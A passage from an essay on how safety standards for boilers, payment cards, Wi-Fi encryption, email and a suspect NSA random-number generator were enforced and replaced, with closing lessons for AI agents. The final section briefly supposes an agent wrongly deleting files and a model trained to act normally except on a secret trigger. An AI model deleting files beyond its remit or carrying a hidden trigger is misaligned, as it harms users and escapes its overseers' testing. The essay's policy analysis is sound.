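Boiler safety laws spread slowly, and coverage still had gaps a century later. South Carolina and Wyoming had no boiler safety law in 2005 (Claims Journal, 2005). St. Louis was exempt from Missouri's inspection law in April 2017, when a van-sized boiler flew out of a box factory and landed in a neighbouring business. At least three people died (Claims Journal, *Experts Question Missouri City’s Boiler Standards After Blast*, 2017). The accident alone doesn't show whether an inspection would have prevented it.

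### Payment cards

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks are private companies that imposed safety rules through contracts. Their main technical standard, EMV (named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa), covers cards with chips. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip uses a secret key to calculate a new code for each purchase, so a thief can't reuse an old one.

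For years American shops had little reason to buy chip readers, because the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss from a counterfeit. In October 2015 the card networks shifted liability for most in-store purchases. If a thief used a counterfeit of a chip card in a shop that could read only stripes, the shop or its bank now had to pay. This changed the payoffs of a social dilemma without requiring the networks to inspect shops. Suppose counterfeits used at a shop cause $3,000 in losses a year and a chip reader costs $1,000. The reader would have saved the shop nothing under the old rule, but under the new one it could save the shop a net $2,000 in the first year.

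Visa reported that counterfeit fraud was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 at American merchants with chip readers, and 62% lower across all American merchants. The overall drop shows that criminals had not simply moved to shops that still used magnetic stripes. Many did move online, where shops never read the chip. Federal Reserve figures show that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, leaving the total slightly higher. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chips probably explain only part of the shift.

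The networks also require shops and payment companies to follow PCI DSS, a set of security rules for handling card data introduced in 2004. If a shop breaks the rules, the networks can fine its bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. The benefit of this standard is harder to measure. The retailer Target said that auditors had certified it as compliant in September 2013. Two months later, attackers began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its systems. The certificate was a poor guide to whether attackers could get in, though Target might have had more breaches without the rules.

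### WEP

IEEE's first Wi-Fi standard, from 1997, included a weak security scheme called WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy), which was supposed to make a radio link about as private as a cable. WEP encrypted each packet of data with a secret key and a 24-bit number that was meant to vary. Repeating a number helps an eavesdropper, and only about 16.8 million numbers are available. If a device picks them at random, the chance of a repeat reaches 50% after about 4,800 packets, which a busy network can send in seconds.

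In 2001 the cryptographers Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir found a more serious weakness in WEP, which let attackers work out the key. By 2007 researchers could do this in under a minute. Unlike Heartbleed, which was a bug in one library's code, this flaw was in the standard, so a manufacturer that wrote its own WEP software and followed the specification was still vulnerable.

The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, introduced a stopgap called WPA in 2003. Its designers made it simple enough for much existing equipment to run after a software update. A stronger replacement, WPA2, followed in 2004, and the alliance required it in newly certified devices from March 2006. Manufacturers wanted the alliance's logo on their boxes, so the requirement worked well for new products, but it did nothing about the old ones that people kept using.

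In 2005 attackers got into the systems of TJX, an American retailer, through a store's wireless network, which used the WEP encryption standard. The company later reported the theft of data from at least 45.7 million cards. Card networks could impose security requirements on shops, which the Wi-Fi Alliance could not. A revision of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, prohibited new WEP systems after March 2009 and existing ones after June 2010, nine years after researchers had shown how to recover a WEP key.

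There is no good count of WEP break-ins before and after the replacement, since an eavesdropper may leave no trace. Home routers that came with encryption switched on also made Wi-Fi safer, and encrypted websites reduced what an eavesdropper could read.

### Email

Email's standard had no protection against impersonation. The protocol published in 1982 lets a sender write any address in the "From" line, just as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Engineers later added three optional checks:

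- **SPF** (2006) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, list the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** (2007) attaches a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check against the domain's published key.
- **DMARC** (2012) tells receiving servers what to do with a message if neither check confirms the domain in the "From" line.

A bank that adopted all three email authentication standards protected its customers only if their email providers checked messages for compliance. A provider that rejected every unverified message would have blocked a lot of genuine mail. These problems slowed adoption. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023), Google admitted that it was "still sometimes impossible" to verify a sender.

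In early 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Gmail slows down their mail if it fails the DKIM check or if the domain has no DMARC policy, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Companies had a strong reason to comply, because otherwise their receipts and password resets would reach many customers late. In the first sixty days of the year, 2.5 million domains adopted email authentication or a DMARC policy.

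That count comes from Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells authentication services, but it also relays Google's own figures, which show a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. If both figures cover the same messages and period, there would otherwise have been about 408 billion unauthenticated messages, and about 143 billion were still sent.

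Unauthenticated mail can fall without fraud falling, because a criminal can register a domain that looks like a bank's and authenticate it correctly, or break into a real employee's account. In business email compromise, criminals trick companies into sending them money. The FBI received 21,489 complaints about it in 2023 and 21,442 in 2024, and reported losses fell only from $2.9 billion to $2.8 billion. Losses might have risen without the new rules, but the complaints show little sign of a large benefit in the first year.

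Keeping inboxes usable still depends mostly on private filters. Google says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year, which is roughly 20 times the reduction it reported in unauthenticated mail. Authentication gives each company's filter more reliable information about the sender, and the company still decides what to block.

### A random-number standard with a suspected backdoor

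Encryption depends on keys that attackers can't guess, so computers need a good source of random-looking numbers. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Anyone who knew a secret relationship between its two published constants could observe a little of the output and predict the rest.

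Cryptographers had pointed out this risk while the standard was still a draft. According to a review by outside experts published by NIST (2014), the drafters then added an optional method for generating different constants, but recommended the original ones and required products to include them to pass NIST's validation programme. NIST made no bigger changes because the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and NIST thought a backdoor was unlikely. It later concluded that it should have considered whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain a backdoor, rather than whether this one did.

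In 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly showed how such a backdoor would work. The standard stayed in place until September 2013, when news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Within days, NIST (2013) advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. The final standard without it, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015), came out nine years after the original.

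More than 50 validated products included Dual_EC_DRBG, though some used another generator by default. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) examines Juniper Networks' NetScreen security devices. Juniper added the algorithm to their software in 2008, chose its own constant, and intended to pass the output through a second generator. This would have hidden the numbers an attacker needed, but a programming error kept the second generator from running.

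In 2012 an intruder changed Juniper's source code, replacing the company's constant for generating random numbers with a different one. Whoever made the change could probably decrypt private connections through the affected devices until December 2015. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing that the second random number generator was idle. Tests of the output wouldn't have exposed the new constant, since the numbers looked as random as before.

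Nobody outside has established how much traffic the intruder read, so the harm is impossible to measure. Juniper's programming error and the break-in contributed to the harm, but NIST had also approved a design with an unnecessary weakness as part of the standard. Publication helped outsiders find that weakness, but the drafting process gave them too little power to remove it. NIST acknowledged that some of the NSA's comments on its drafts were never made public. Its advisers recommended more open competitions and more in-house cryptographers, so that NIST could reject the NSA's advice.

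### Enforcement and replacement

| Standard | Safety at the start | Who could enforce it | How people replaced or repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler code | Central purpose | Insurers and state inspectors | New editions, with separate rules for old boilers |
| EMV chips | Central purpose | Card networks, by shifting liability | Shops bought new readers and banks issued new cards |
| PCI DSS | Central purpose | Card networks, by contract | New versions with deadlines |
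| WEP | Included, but weak | Wi-Fi Alliance for new devices, card networks for shops | WPA after two years, though old devices remained |
| Email | No sender authentication | Nobody at first, then large email providers | Optional additions over several decades |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Included, with a suspected backdoor | NIST's validation programme | Three alternatives in the same standard, but withdrawal took nine years |

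Safety features in the first version of a standard helped only when they were sound. The first email standards had none. WEP, the original encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, was flawed, and it may have been worse for some users than no encryption because it gave them false confidence.

Enforcement seems to matter more. EMV had existed for about two decades before the liability shift pushed most American shops to use it, and email authentication spread quickly once Gmail began slowing messages that lacked it. Both enforcers controlled something people needed, either card payments or access to customers' inboxes. But enforcement can spread a mistake, as NIST's validation programme did by requiring the suspect constants. Six standards are too few to separate these effects properly, particularly as boilers and cards also had the best records of accidents and losses.

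A flawed standard was easiest to replace where an alternative already existed. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG could switch to one of the other three generators, often by changing a setting. Nobody could switch off email's old protocol without cutting people off from one another, so engineers had to add protections around it. Network effects create this problem, and MCP could face it if a serious flaw turned up in its basic design.

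### Pressure limits and AI behaviour

An inspector can test a boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the permitted limit. The limit is the same whatever the owner uses the steam for. But whether an AI agent is right to delete a file might depend on who owns the file, whether a copy exists and what the user meant. A standard can require the agent to ask first, but good judgement would be much harder to specify.

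Testing an AI agent also takes more work than inspecting a boiler. To be 95% confident that an agent wrongly deletes files in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, an inspector would need to run about 30,000 test tasks with no wrong deletions, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. The result would apply only to that version of the model and to tasks like those in the test. Performance standards for AI would therefore require more frequent testing than the yearly inspections used for boilers.

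Payment cards and email are better comparisons for AI than boilers in one respect, because they also face attackers who look for weaknesses. Blocking one method of attack sent many criminals to another, so an AI standard that listed forbidden requests would need frequent revision. The Juniper case is also relevant, because someone could train a model to behave normally except when it receives a secret trigger, which ordinary tests might never include.

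In other ways AI is easier to fix. A boiler from 1900 could still be running in 1920, while a company that hosts its own model can replace it for every user in a day. Open-weight models are more like old WEP equipment, because people can keep using old copies.

Some AI safety rules, such as requiring a login or a confirmation before each deletion, are nearly as easy to check as a pressure limit. Large AI companies could enforce such rules as Gmail did, for example by refusing to connect their applications to remote MCP servers that don't require a login. This could make a noticeable difference, because Padilla found nearly a quarter of the servers in one scan open to anyone. Some servers offer only harmless public data and would need an exemption. Faveri and colleagues' lessons from other industries also include agreeing early on definitions and measurements, and having ways to verify compliance.

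Insurers could take on part of the work, as they did with boilers. They have few records of AI accidents to base prices on, but the first boiler insurers had few records too. Fitch writes that Hartford's founders probably relied largely on "their best judgment". A bigger difficulty is that AI accidents may not be independent. The Brockton explosion didn't make boilers in other towns explode, so an insurer with customers across the country could pay for the damage. A flaw in a popular AI model could bring claims from thousands of customers in the same week.
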